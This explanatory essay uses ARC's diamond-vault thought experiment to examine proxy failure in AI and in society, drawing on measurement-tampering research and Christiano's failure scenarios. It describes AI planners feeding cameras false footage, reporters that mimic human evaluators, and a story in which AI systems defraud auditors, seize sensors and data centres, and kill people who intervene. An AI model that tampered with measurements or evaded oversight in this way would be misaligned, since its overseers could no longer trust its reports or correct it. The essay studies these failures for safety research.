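# The Diamond-Vault Sensor Tampering Story as a Model of Society-Wide Proxy Failure

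## What happens in the diamond-vault story?

The diamond-vault story is a thought experiment about an AI system guarding a diamond that its owners can see only through a camera. The camera may keep showing the diamond after the diamond is gone. The story comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses it to introduce the open problem of how to train a system to report facts that it uses in making predictions but does not state. ARC calls such facts latent knowledge.

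The story may also apply far beyond machine learning. Governments, companies and voters judge most of what they care about indirectly, through unemployment figures, hospital ratings and safety audits. If these can look good while what they measure gets worse, the vault could be a small model of a society with this problem. Whether it is a good model depends on how the vault works.

### The machinery

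ARC's vault is a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors, traps and anything else that moves on command). The right combination of them would defeat even a very skilled burglar, but the owners do not know that combination, so they build an AI system to run the actuators. They keep the one job they can do themselves, which is judging from the camera image whether the diamond is safe.

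The system has a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People rate some of these forecasts, and the designers train another model to imitate their ratings because there are too many forecasts to rate by hand. A planner then searches through many possible sequences of actions and carries out the one whose forecast footage gets the best rating. ARC suggests picturing the search as brute force. A realistic system would search more cleverly and look again between actions, but the difficulty would be the same.

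In symbols, let *o* be the footage so far, *a* a plan, *P(o, a)* the forecast footage and *R* the rating. The planner chooses

*a\** = arg max over *a* of *R(P(o, a))*,

which is to say the plan with the highest-rated forecast. The diamond appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only through its effect on the footage, and on an ordinary day that is enough, because the usual cause of a picture of a diamond on a pedestal is a diamond on a pedestal.

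People rate the footage rather than the plan because many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Someone who could read a plan line by line would notice the step that disconnects the camera, but the vault's owners see only a long string of motor commands followed by a picture they like.

### Three plans with the same rating

Suppose that a thief is on the way and the planner has three plans to compare, along with the option of doing nothing.

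| Plan | What happens in the room | Forecast footage | Rating | Diamond safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap the thief | The thief never reaches the pedestal | Diamond on pedestal | Good | Yes |
| Swap in a fake | The real diamond leaves; a glass copy stays | Diamond on pedestal | Good | No |
| Feed the camera a stored picture | The real diamond leaves; the pedestal stands empty | Diamond on pedestal | Good | No |
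| Do nothing | The real diamond leaves; the pedestal stands empty | Empty pedestal | Bad | No |

The last row shows that the ratings have some value, since raters catch a plain theft every time. They cannot tell the first three rows apart, because they see only the footage, and it is the same in all three.

A tie between the two plans would be bad enough, but the planner will prefer the stored picture if it earns a good rating more reliably than the trap. Suppose the trap holds the thief 95 times in 100, while the stored picture reaches the screen without a flicker 99 times in 100. If a good rating counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the trap has an expected rating of 0.95 and the stored picture 0.99, so the planner runs the stored picture.

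In Scott Alexander's retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The person watching sees a diamond and marks the episode as a success, so training pushes the system towards helping thieves do this. On Alexander's account, the system cooperates because it was built to earn good ratings and cooperating earns them, not because the thief outwitted it. This requires no malice or wish to deceive on the system's part. Additional cameras would make the trick harder, and ARC thought them sensible but not something to rely on.

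### Why the predictor seems to know

Two of the three plans lose the diamond with no sign of it on screen. Even so, the predictor's computation must reflect, in some form, whether the camera still shows the room, or its forecasts of the footage would be wrong. Suppose the stored picture was taken on Tuesday, when the glass case had a small smudge, and a cleaner wiped the smudge away on Wednesday. A predictor that treated the camera as live would forecast clean glass for Thursday, but the footage would show the smudge.

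The whole story depends on the claim that the predictor "knows" the picture is false. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and had no formal definition of knowledge, so they used informal signs instead. The question should concern something definite in the world, such as whether a diamond is in a room. The system should handle the relevant words well enough to predict how people would use them, including in hypothetical cases. Some feature of its computation should reliably track the fact, and that tracking should be part of the reason its forecasts are accurate. ARC did not claim that these signs define knowledge. It used them to pick out cases so clear that nobody would argue about them, and a predictor that correctly forecasts a false picture looks like such a case.

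It is less clear whether the predictor will represent the fact in a form anyone could recognise. A person might think of the diamond's location as one variable with a few values, such as in the vault, in the robber's bag, or out of the country. The predictor might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what matter is there. Translating between these is easy enough in principle, since one can check each point to find the diamond. ARC worried more about predictors whose concepts do not correspond neatly to human ones, a problem it called ontology mismatch.

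### Two reporters that pass the same test

If the predictor's computation contains the fact, the owners could try asking for it. ARC proposed adding a reporter, a second output on the same network that shares the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and training it to answer questions in ordinary language. Before approving a plan, the owners ask the reporter whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal. For the three plans above, an honest reporter answers yes, no and no. The owners can reject a plan because the answer is "no", without understanding how the trick works.

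Training the reporter is difficult because people must supply questions with correct answers, and they can do this only when they can tell what happened. The natural approach is therefore to let a weak AI run the vault for a while. Its plans are simple and its attempts at tampering are clumsy, so people can label every episode with confidence. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer truthfully in these easy cases will also do so in the hard ones.

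ARC described two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor's computation implies about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Four episodes show when the two reporters agree and when they differ.

| Episode | What people believe | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
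|---|---|---|---|
| The trap catches the thief | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks off with it in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| The thief tapes up a photograph with its edges showing | It is gone | No | No |
| The thief replaces the camera feed without a trace | It is there | No | Yes |

Only the first three kinds of episode can appear in the training data with correct labels. The two reporters give the same answers on those episodes and get the same score, so nothing in the data steers gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors) toward one over the other. Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious which reporter training would find, and that this was enough to worry them. If training finds the human simulator, the owners are no better off than they were without a reporter, because any plan that fools people will also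 get a reassuring answer from the reporter.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. Suppose that in one of 10,000 training episodes, a theft fools the labellers and they write down "yes". The direct translator answers "no" and is marked wrong, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a perfect score.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into theorems. Its setting is more general than the vault. An agent answers questions, an evaluator marks the answers, and some of the facts are hidden from the evaluator. An agent is called honest if it gives the answer that its own model of the world makes most probable, so an honest agent can be wrong, just as a direct translator can pass on a predictor's error. The first result on evaluators assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes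 during training and that the pattern of those mistakes is learnable. Every agent that performs optimally by the evaluator's marks, across all changes of circumstance, then repeats the evaluator's judgments, right or wrong. The second result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no preference among such fully capable agents, it may still produce the one that copies the evaluator.

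One illustration is a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the labels don't determine whether the system has learned to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two would give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

The second theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely. It also does not cover methods that examine a network's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. The design proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) is only a partial remedy. It requires a model to state its reasoning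 about hidden facts in explicit sentences, which can help only with knowledge the model can put into words.

### The picture as a proxy

The owners want a safe diamond, but they pursue a picture of one. The picture is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of something harder to measure. According to Goodhart's law, the usual warning about proxies, a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying point about British monetary policy in 1975. For example, a school test score is a fair guide to what pupils have learned when little depends on it. Once a school's funding depends on the score, teachers have a reason to drill the types of question that appear on the test, and scores can rise with little change in what the pupils understand.

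John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, gathered cases of this kind from government, management, machine learning, ecology and neuroscience, and proposed calling them all *proxy failure*. In their general pattern, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it, which creates pressure that pulls the proxy away from the goal. For the vault, it matters that the failure is often partial and happens only where nothing in the system holds that pressure in check. No one has to intend the failure, because selection by the proxy is enough. This fits the planner, whose only purpose is to find highly rated footage.

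The vault story distinguishes two kinds of proxy failure, a poor proxy and a corrupted reading. Let *D* stand for whether the real diamond is in the vault, *X* for what is physically in front of the camera, and *Y* for what appears on the screen. The owners care about *D* but see *Y*. When the planner swaps in a fake, *Y* still records *X* accurately, but *X* is a poor proxy for *D* because an object can look like the owners' diamond without being it. When the planner feeds the camera a stored picture, *Y* no longer records *X*. The reading is then corrupted, however good a proxy *X* is for *D*.

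Both problems occur in the school. Drilling for the test produces real scores that mean less than they used to, while a teacher who changes pupils' answers produces scores that don't reflect what the pupils wrote. A broader examination makes drilling less worthwhile but doesn't stop the teacher from changing answers. Sealing the answer sheets prevents those changes but doesn't reduce the drilling. Strictly, *tampering* means making a report look good by interfering with how it is produced, so only the corrupted reading counts. ARC used the term more broadly, with good reason, because a reporter ought to reveal both the fake and the false feed. The distinction matters to anyone repairing official statistics because it determines what they need to repair.

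### What ARC set aside

ARC chose the diamond because it raises so few other questions. Christiano and colleagues restricted themselves to "narrow elicitation", meaning questions that already make sense to people and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what happened. They listed many topics they were not trying to address, including the complexity and incoherence of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, milder forms of optimisation, and Goodhart's law. Leaving out Goodhart's law is a little surprising, since the vault illustrates it so naturally. But ARC was asking how to get the facts out of a system once it has found a plan that looks good but is bad, not how often or how strongly a search is drawn to such plans.

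ARC worked through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. A single coherent counterexample defeats a proposal, however unlikely the situation.

In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool another person who is watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, supplies the labels. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the answer wrong and is penalized. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough person who checks all hundred. This reporter passes every test a human operator could set, but fails when the AI uses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors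 that no human knows.

In another round, the builder penalises complicated reporters. This should favour the translator, which only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's computation, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The breaker imagines a predictor so large, and so remote from human concepts, that translating even one of them takes more machinery than imitating a person, so the penalty favours the human simulator instead.

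The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set such a demanding standard because it feared that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find another. It also thought that testing ideas on paper against simple, extreme cases was quicker than building each one. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for proposals, received 197, and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions.

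These choices suit ARC's purpose, but they limit what the story can prove about a society. A counterexample shows that a failure is possible and how it would happen, but not how often such failures occur. The story therefore can't show that a particular country's crime figures or hospital ratings are false, which would take evidence about the figures and the hospitals. A diamond is also a much simpler thing to want than a good society. Everyone who owns the vault agrees on what they are guarding, and one look inside would settle whether it is still there. People who agree on every fact about food prices may still disagree about whether cheap food is worth the loss of small farms, and an honest reporter could not settle that for them.

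## How could a whole society come to resemble the vault?

In 2019 and again in 2021, Paul Christiano described a society in the position of the vault's owners, before ARC published the vault story later in 2021. Both accounts begin with companies, police forces and investors using machine learning to get better at things they already do, rather than with an AI guarding a treasure.

### Goals that are easy to measure

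*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep whichever works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever would win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that gives a clear result soon. They are little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for. The effects of good advice might take twenty years to appear, and even then nobody could be sure what would have happened without it, so the adviser has to understand why the advice is good.

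The same contrast appears in five pairs of goals.

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

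Institutions already lean towards goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning widens the gap between pursuing these goals and pursuing what they stand for, because it can try a vast number of strategies and use the measured result of each to improve the next. A police chief who tests ten policies a year may never find the one that makes victims give up on filing complaints. A search through ten million policies probably will, and the crime figures will make that policy look like a success. The search does little to prevent crime unless someone can tell which policies actually prevented any.

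Christiano described four institutions whose proxies stopped tracking what they were meant to measure. Corporations serve customers because that earns a profit, until they can earn more from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors try to use their profits to change the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who only persuade them that they have changed it. Police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but eventually do this by hiding their own failures and intimidating the public. Legislation comes to look as if it solves problems while citizens lose the ability to perceive them. These examples include both of the vault's failures. The corporation's profit is real but has become a poor proxy for value to customers, like the glass copy on the pedestal. The police force's complaint figures are a corrupted reading, like the stored picture.

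People would notice much of this early on and respond with better proxies and with rules against the worst abuses. *What failure looks like* predicts that these repairs will work for a while, then stop working when society becomes too complicated for people to design the next repair by thinking it through. The repairers then have to use trial and error too, so they need a score of their own. Suppose a regulator trains an AI system to stop companies manipulating their customers, and scores it by how few customers say they feel manipulated. The system can improve its score by making the manipulation harder to notice. By this stage, any large reform also has to overcome millions of other systems whose simple goals it would set back.

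A society can come to resemble the vault without conditions getting worse in every respect. In the 2019 essay, people really do get richer for a time, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. The first thing people lose is the ability to steer society towards a future they have thought about and chosen. The essay's second part is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and may one day seize it suddenly, but the first part does not depend on it.

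### When every check needs another check

Christiano's second story, from 2021, is about a society that takes the repairs seriously. Machine learning systems run factories, shipping and construction, and investors fund new plants based on automated forecasts and audits. At first people can follow what is going on, but then the designs become too complicated for anyone to assess, and people start judging them by results. They can see that a factory's products sell and its shareholders get paid, even though they can't say why it has a certain layout.

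Judging by results soon leads to fraud.

| System | What people rewarded | What the system did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | A growing balance | Put the client's money into a Ponzi scheme | Penalise gains that later prove fraudulent |
| Factory | A good quarterly report | Colluded with its auditors to invent value | Use the corrected figures and add a large penalty |
| Drones in a war game | News that the city was safe | Let the enemy take the city and corrupted the messages coming out | Check against satellites and other sources |

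These repairs are sensible, and they work in the story, but they can't deter fraud that is never discovered. Suppose a factory can honestly report earnings of $8 million. It can also report $12 million by using a trick that auditors will uncover within a year, or one that nobody will ever uncover. If the penalty for discovered fraud is $20 million, honest reporting is worth $8 million, the detectable fraud loses $8 million, and the undetectable fraud is worth $12 million. Honest reporting is the best option only while the system can't find an undetectable trick, so the penalty protects the owners less as the system gets better at finding such tricks.

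People in the story keep strengthening the checks. They audit the auditors, record their emails and put cameras in their offices, so that a threat against an auditor will show up somewhere. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others are still recording. Other systems forecast what all these sensors will show, so that people can reject any plan likely to lead to a suspicious reading later.

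The economy becomes increasingly hard for people to understand. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives can talk sensibly about their own companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. People could still shut the automated economy down, but a country that did so alone would be unable to defend itself, and its AI systems can support this with good forecasts. People also have new homes and excellent products, and they are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

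Next, warnings lose their value. At first, watchdogs can explain why some obscure development might cause trouble, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell a serious warning from a bogus one. Auditors trained to reassure always find nothing wrong, and those trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a person could follow. Inspectors who take a factory apart find heaps of components whose purpose they can't work out.

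Finally the machines take over the sensors. They plant flaws in some, destroy others, seize the data centres and replace the incoming records with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. A system whose goal is that no trouble ever shows up has reason to do this even when its reports are already good, because controlling the reports completely is more reliable than keeping the world in order. The vault's planner preferred the stored picture to the trap for the same reason.

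Christiano introduced this as a story in which aligning AI proves somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of the three, meaning that he expected events to go that far in the stated direction only about one time in five or ten. Multiplying the three figures would not give the chance of the whole story, because a bad outcome is more likely if alignment is hard. He also assumed that systems would go on pursuing the kind of goal that their training rewarded, though he took seriously the possibility that they would not. He doubted that society would be so well organised, and thought a likely alternative was a messier breakdown, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere and nobody able to restore order.

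The story describes how diligence could fail, without predicting that it will. Its most doubtful step is the one where all the checks become useless together. In the story, this happens because nearly every builder, auditor and inspector is by then an AI system that people have trained to avoid reported trouble, and because people can't tell which systems are right when they disagree. If rival systems could expose one another with evidence people could check, the last stages might never happen.

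### Losing influence while the figures are true

A society could also lose control without any false reports. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in part because they need people to function. People exert some of their influence deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more of it comes from being needed. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output pays for labour.

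If AI systems can do the work, this second kind of influence weakens, and the first may weaken too. Governments that live on oil revenue suggest how this might happen, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. People also can't count on one part of society to protect them from another. A state might tax AI profits and share out the money so that people without jobs can still buy what they need, but citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer relies on their work.

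Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's 2019 essay as earlier work, but their argument assumes less than his stories do. AI systems need not deceive anyone or plan to seize power, and each could do exactly what its owner asks. National output could grow quickly, and official statistics could measure that growth correctly, even as a growing share of the output became useless to people. In the vault's terms, the screen would accurately show what was in front of the camera, but that would no longer be the diamond. Better audits would not help, because the accounts would already be accurate.

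Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national output as a category separate from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without human supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether people can understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

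These measures would be worth having, since ordinary growth statistics don't show the difference between a company that people run and one that they merely own. But they are also proxies. The chief executives in Christiano's second story, who sign every decision and recite what their assistants tell them, would count as human decision-makers. A better test might be how often executives overrule the advice they get and whether they can explain why, though a company that knew about the test could stage a few harmless disagreements. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty, that many of these systems offer no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people.

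### Does AI favour what people can check?

Christiano's argument assumes that AI will be better at pursuing goals people can score than goals they can't. This was mostly a prediction in 2019, but by late 2026 there was direct evidence for part of it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and performance on open-ended ones. They are testing AI agents on long, messy projects, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

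Tests by the evaluation organisation METR suggest the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were improving rapidly at abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, but difficult when success is vague or takes years to confirm,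 as in choosing a new research direction.

The evidence so far supports Christiano's premise, but it does not show that AI will always be poor at judgment. If AI became as good at helping Bob think as at winning his vote, and people used it to help them think, the argument would be much weaker.

It might be hard to tell when that had happened. Open-ended work has no automatic check, so people score it by reading it and judging whether it is good. A model that gives wise advice will score well, but so will one that has learned what sounds wise to the graders. This is the same problem as ARC's two reporters, and here the graders may never learn which kind of model they had.

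What AI systems do well is also weak evidence of what institutions try to achieve. A police force with excellent software for reducing reported crime might still use it with care, and none of these tests measures whether it would. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capabilities. If they are right, people will have more time to find out which proxies are failing, but the delay will not improve the proxies.

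### Three objections

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (Grue_Slinky, 2019) raises three objections, without claiming that any of them is decisive. The first is that people have coped with powerful new methods before. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently finds the best solution to many kinds of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. When it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, he took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up on the method and ate sensibly.

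On this view, people try a new tool on everything, quickly find out where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. That fairly describes most software, and it suggests that failures of the kind Christiano feared will usually be brief and local. But this approach worked for Dantzig because he could see what was wrong with the answer, and because the answer had no effect until somebody acted on it. The systems in Christiano's stories act for themselves, and their bad solutions look as good as their good ones. A closer parallel would be a diet that met every target but slowly damaged the liver, which Dantzig might well have followed. The objection therefore holds as long as people can recognise a bad answer before it does much harm, and they already can in a great deal of what they use AI for.

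Grue_Slinky's second objection was that machine learning was already in wide use, so the scenario should have begun to appear, but there was no particular sign of it. One answer comes from *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), which interprets Christiano's scenario as applying only once AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. This explains why the 2010s looked normal, but it also makes the scenario hard to test before it is too late, which should lower confidence in it.

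A better answer would point to early examples. One that Clarke offered was recommendation algorithms, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks make people's opinions more extreme because extreme people click more predictably. Another was crime-prediction software, which police departments kept using despite its racial bias because it was cheap and helped them meet their targets. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the second example was unclear, because people might prefer the software even after careful thought if the realistic alternative was more crime, higher costs and the biases of human officers. Clarke accepted the point. The newer findings on verifiable tasks strengthen the case that AI has this tendency, but they do not show that it makes institutions drift from their purposes, so the objection still stands on that point.

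The third objection was that measurability is only one of many things that make a task hard for AI. Deep learning also needs large amounts of data, and in 2019 it was weak at working out causes. National output is easy to measure, but yearly figures supply a few hundred data points at most, far too few to train on. One could tell a gloomy story about any of these weaknesses, so why single out measurability? Later work gives this objection some support. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) traces the uneven abilities of AI to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, including episodic memory, common sense and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. These functions differ from social goals that resist measurement, but in both cases the difficulty comes from a missing training signal.

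Even so, there is a good reason to single out measurement. When an AI system lacks data or misunderstands causes, it usually gets poor results, so its owners notice the problem and try to fix it. But when it pursues a bad proxy, its results are excellent by the only standard its owners are using, so they see nothing to fix.

### Would people turn back?

A bad proxy does lasting damage only if people fail to replace it. Clarke identified five mechanisms that could stop them:

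- **Competition:** a company or government that gives up AI falls behind those that keep it, even if all of them would be better off stopping together.
- **Regulatory capture:** the people who profit from these systems lobby against restrictions.
- **Ambiguity:** the available figures look good, so anyone who thinks that something is wrong has little to point to.
- **Dependency:** once AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools close, and nobody is left to take the work back.
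- **Opposition:** the AI systems themselves resist changes that would lower their scores.

The first three can delay a response, while the last two could make the situation permanent. Shah likewise thought dependency and opposition mattered most.

All of these have happened before in some form. Competition, lobbying and genuine doubt slowed action on climate change. Early farmers were arguably less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming spread because it supported larger populations. After some generations, people could not easily go back. Clarke's closest parallel is New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and a tribe that refused to trade risked facing neighbours with guns. In 1848 alone, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British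 had settled in large numbers, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

New Zealand is a useful comparison because each decision to trade made sense for the tribe that took it. But Clarke chose all three cases because people got stuck, so they can show that the mechanisms are real but not how often people get stuck. Clarke suggested looking for cases where people faced the same pressures and escaped them. The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is an obvious candidate, since manufacturers had money at stake and governments still acted together.

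It is also unclear how bad a locked-in future would be. Clarke's possibilities range from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which the proxies turn out to capture most of what people value. Clarke thought Christiano had in mind an outcome between these, where the world is better than today's but people have only a small say over the long-term future. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might not call that a failure.

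Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios include too little resistance. The criticism is mainly of Kulveit and colleagues and of another account in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse, but in Jedlička's view neither allows enough for feedback that slows or reverses the process. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and on different terms. People may even change what companies build by reacting to powerful AI before it exists.

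This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a slow and peaceful loss of control. It has less force against Christiano, who expected public anger and reform movements but thought that they would be poorly aimed, and that a country that slowed down would fall behind. It also works better for harms that people can notice for themselves. The textile workers did not need a report to know that they had lost their wages. People who lose a job or a reliable income will probably resist, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of harm in the worse versions of their scenario. But if the water supply is slowly contaminated and the laboratories all report that it is clean, the people drinking it have no reason to protest until they fall ill, and perhaps not even then.

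Differences between countries could help reveal these hidden harms if one country kept its human inspectors. If they failed the same kind of water that passed tests elsewhere, people would have a reason to investigate. The comparison would last only as long as that country could sustain the difference, which is where Clarke's first mechanism applies. Jedlička does not claim that resistance must succeed. Societies have often corrected themselves, but the ones that failed to are easy to overlook, and events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before any revolt.

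## What in a society corresponds to the diamond, the camera and the tampering?

A town that drinks contaminated water while its laboratories report clean samples is much like the vault. The water is the diamond, the laboratory report is the picture on the screen, and the people who read the report are the owners. The other parts of the story are harder to match, and some have no counterpart.

| Part of the vault | Social counterpart | How close is the match? |
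|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Conditions, such as health, safety and food supply | Partial: the owners guard one object, while a society wants many things and its members rank them differently |
| Camera | Reports, and the measurers who produce them | Close for a single figure, except that people run the instruments and the readings affect their careers |
| Human judge | Voters, ministers, investors | Fails: the judges live inside the vault |
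| Predictor | Forecasters, officials and the models they use | Fails as a single predictor: many people each hold a piece of the knowledge |
| Planner | Governments, agencies and companies that choose whatever will get a good rating | Fails as a single planner: many actors search, and for different things |
| Reporter | Auditors, inspectors, journalists, whistleblowers | Close in purpose, though these people have employers and can keep quiet |
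| Tampering plan | Any step that improves a report without improving conditions | Close for forged records, looser for other methods |

A ministry that used one AI forecasting model to choose all its policies would come closer to having a single planner and predictor, but it would still have the wrong kind of judge.

### The judge lives in the vault

The vault's owners learn about the diamond only from the screen, but citizens also learn about conditions by living in them, as the textile workers did when they lost their wages. This gives a society a check that the vault lacks. The check is limited because one person sees only a few cases. A shopkeeper who has had three break-ins this year, for example, cannot tell whether they are bad luck or part of a trend.

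In ARC's story, the owners sit outside the vault and rate pictures, and the planner does nothing to them. A government or company, by contrast, can influence the people who rate it, because they live inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues saw this danger in an AI system that acts for people over many years, because making their future selves easy to please might take less effort than serving them. They proposed having one group evaluate a possible future and a different group live in it, so that nothing the system did to the second group could raise its score. A country can do this only in part, for example by inviting foreign auditors. At an election, the voters who judge a government are the people it has spent several years trying to persuade.

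The judges also disagree about which picture looks good. The vault's planner always gains by showing the diamond, but an opposition party or a police chief who wants a bigger budget may gain from showing an empty pedestal. Gibilisco and Horz (2026), in *Juking the Stats*, model an offender who may break the law and an enforcer who chooses how hard to work and what to report. The enforcer cares about the impression the report gives, and so may misreport. The model can have several equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour), and the enforcer may overreport crime as well as underreport it.

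### Five ways for reports and conditions to part

Suppose a hospital has to see emergency patients within four hours and publishes the share it sees in time. The crudest way to raise that share is to falsify the records. For example, a clerk changes the recorded time at which a doctor saw a patient from 2:40 to 1:55. This is the plainest form of tampering, and it corresponds to the stored picture in the vault because the record no longer depends on what happened.

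The hospital could also shorten its recorded waits without falsifying them. If the clock starts when a patient comes through the door, managers can leave patients waiting in ambulances outside. This corresponds to the glass copy on the pedestal, so it is tampering in ARC's broader sense but not in the strict one.

The two methods, fooling a measurement and falsifying it, often go together. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the vault as thousands of short computer programs. In each, a list holds a "Diamond" object, a protector and a robber run a few lines of code, and three measurements check the shine, the hardness and the printed description of the contents. In one example the diamond is gone, but an equally hard rock remains, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. The rock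 passes the hardness check and the new code falsifies the other two measurements, so all three come out positive, which the paper calls a fake positive. An investigator who looked only for altered code would have accepted the hardness reading.

A third method is to capture the measurer. If the hospital's managers appoint and promote the auditors who check its waiting times, the auditors can favor the hospital without writing anything false, by sampling the quiet weeks and accepting the first explanation they hear. Capture is tampering when someone arranges it to get better reports, because it interferes with how every later report is made. It can also grow out of shared offices and old friendships without anyone planning it, but readers of the audit are then no better informed than if someone had.

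Redefining what is counted has no close match in the vault, where the owners decide what the word "diamond" means. The hospital might persuade its regulator that a patient has been "seen" once a nurse has said hello. Two honest definitions can give different totals, so a change of definition is not in itself tampering. Washington's police counted 126 homicides in the city in 2025 and the FBI's system counted 116. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), both were correct under their own rules. An attack with pepper spray may count as a simple assault in the city's figures and an aggravated assault in the FBI's. Redefinition becomes tampering when people adopt it to improve a figure and let readers assume that the figure means what it used to. Publishing the old series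 beside the new one for a few years would be an easy way to prevent this.

The last method is neglect. The hospital moves doctors into the emergency department from its cancer follow-up clinic, where nobody times anything. Emergency patients really are seen faster, and the published share is true and means what readers think it means, so this isn't tampering in either sense. The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal while thieves empty the room next door, and even an honest reporter doesn't help until somebody asks about that room. Washington's public crime figures, for example, cover nine categories of offence and count only the gravest offence in each incident, while the FBI's system includes dozens more, such as extortion and identity theft. Neglect is probably the most common of the five methods, because nobody has to lie. Better sensors don't fix it, because someone has to decide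 to measure something new.

### Why does the picture look good?

ARC's own test is whether an observation came about in the expected way. When people look safe on camera, the expected explanation is that they are safe and working cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues listed other ways to get the same footage. The data might not come from the camera at all, the camera might point at a moving picture, or the people in view might be actors trained to look happy.

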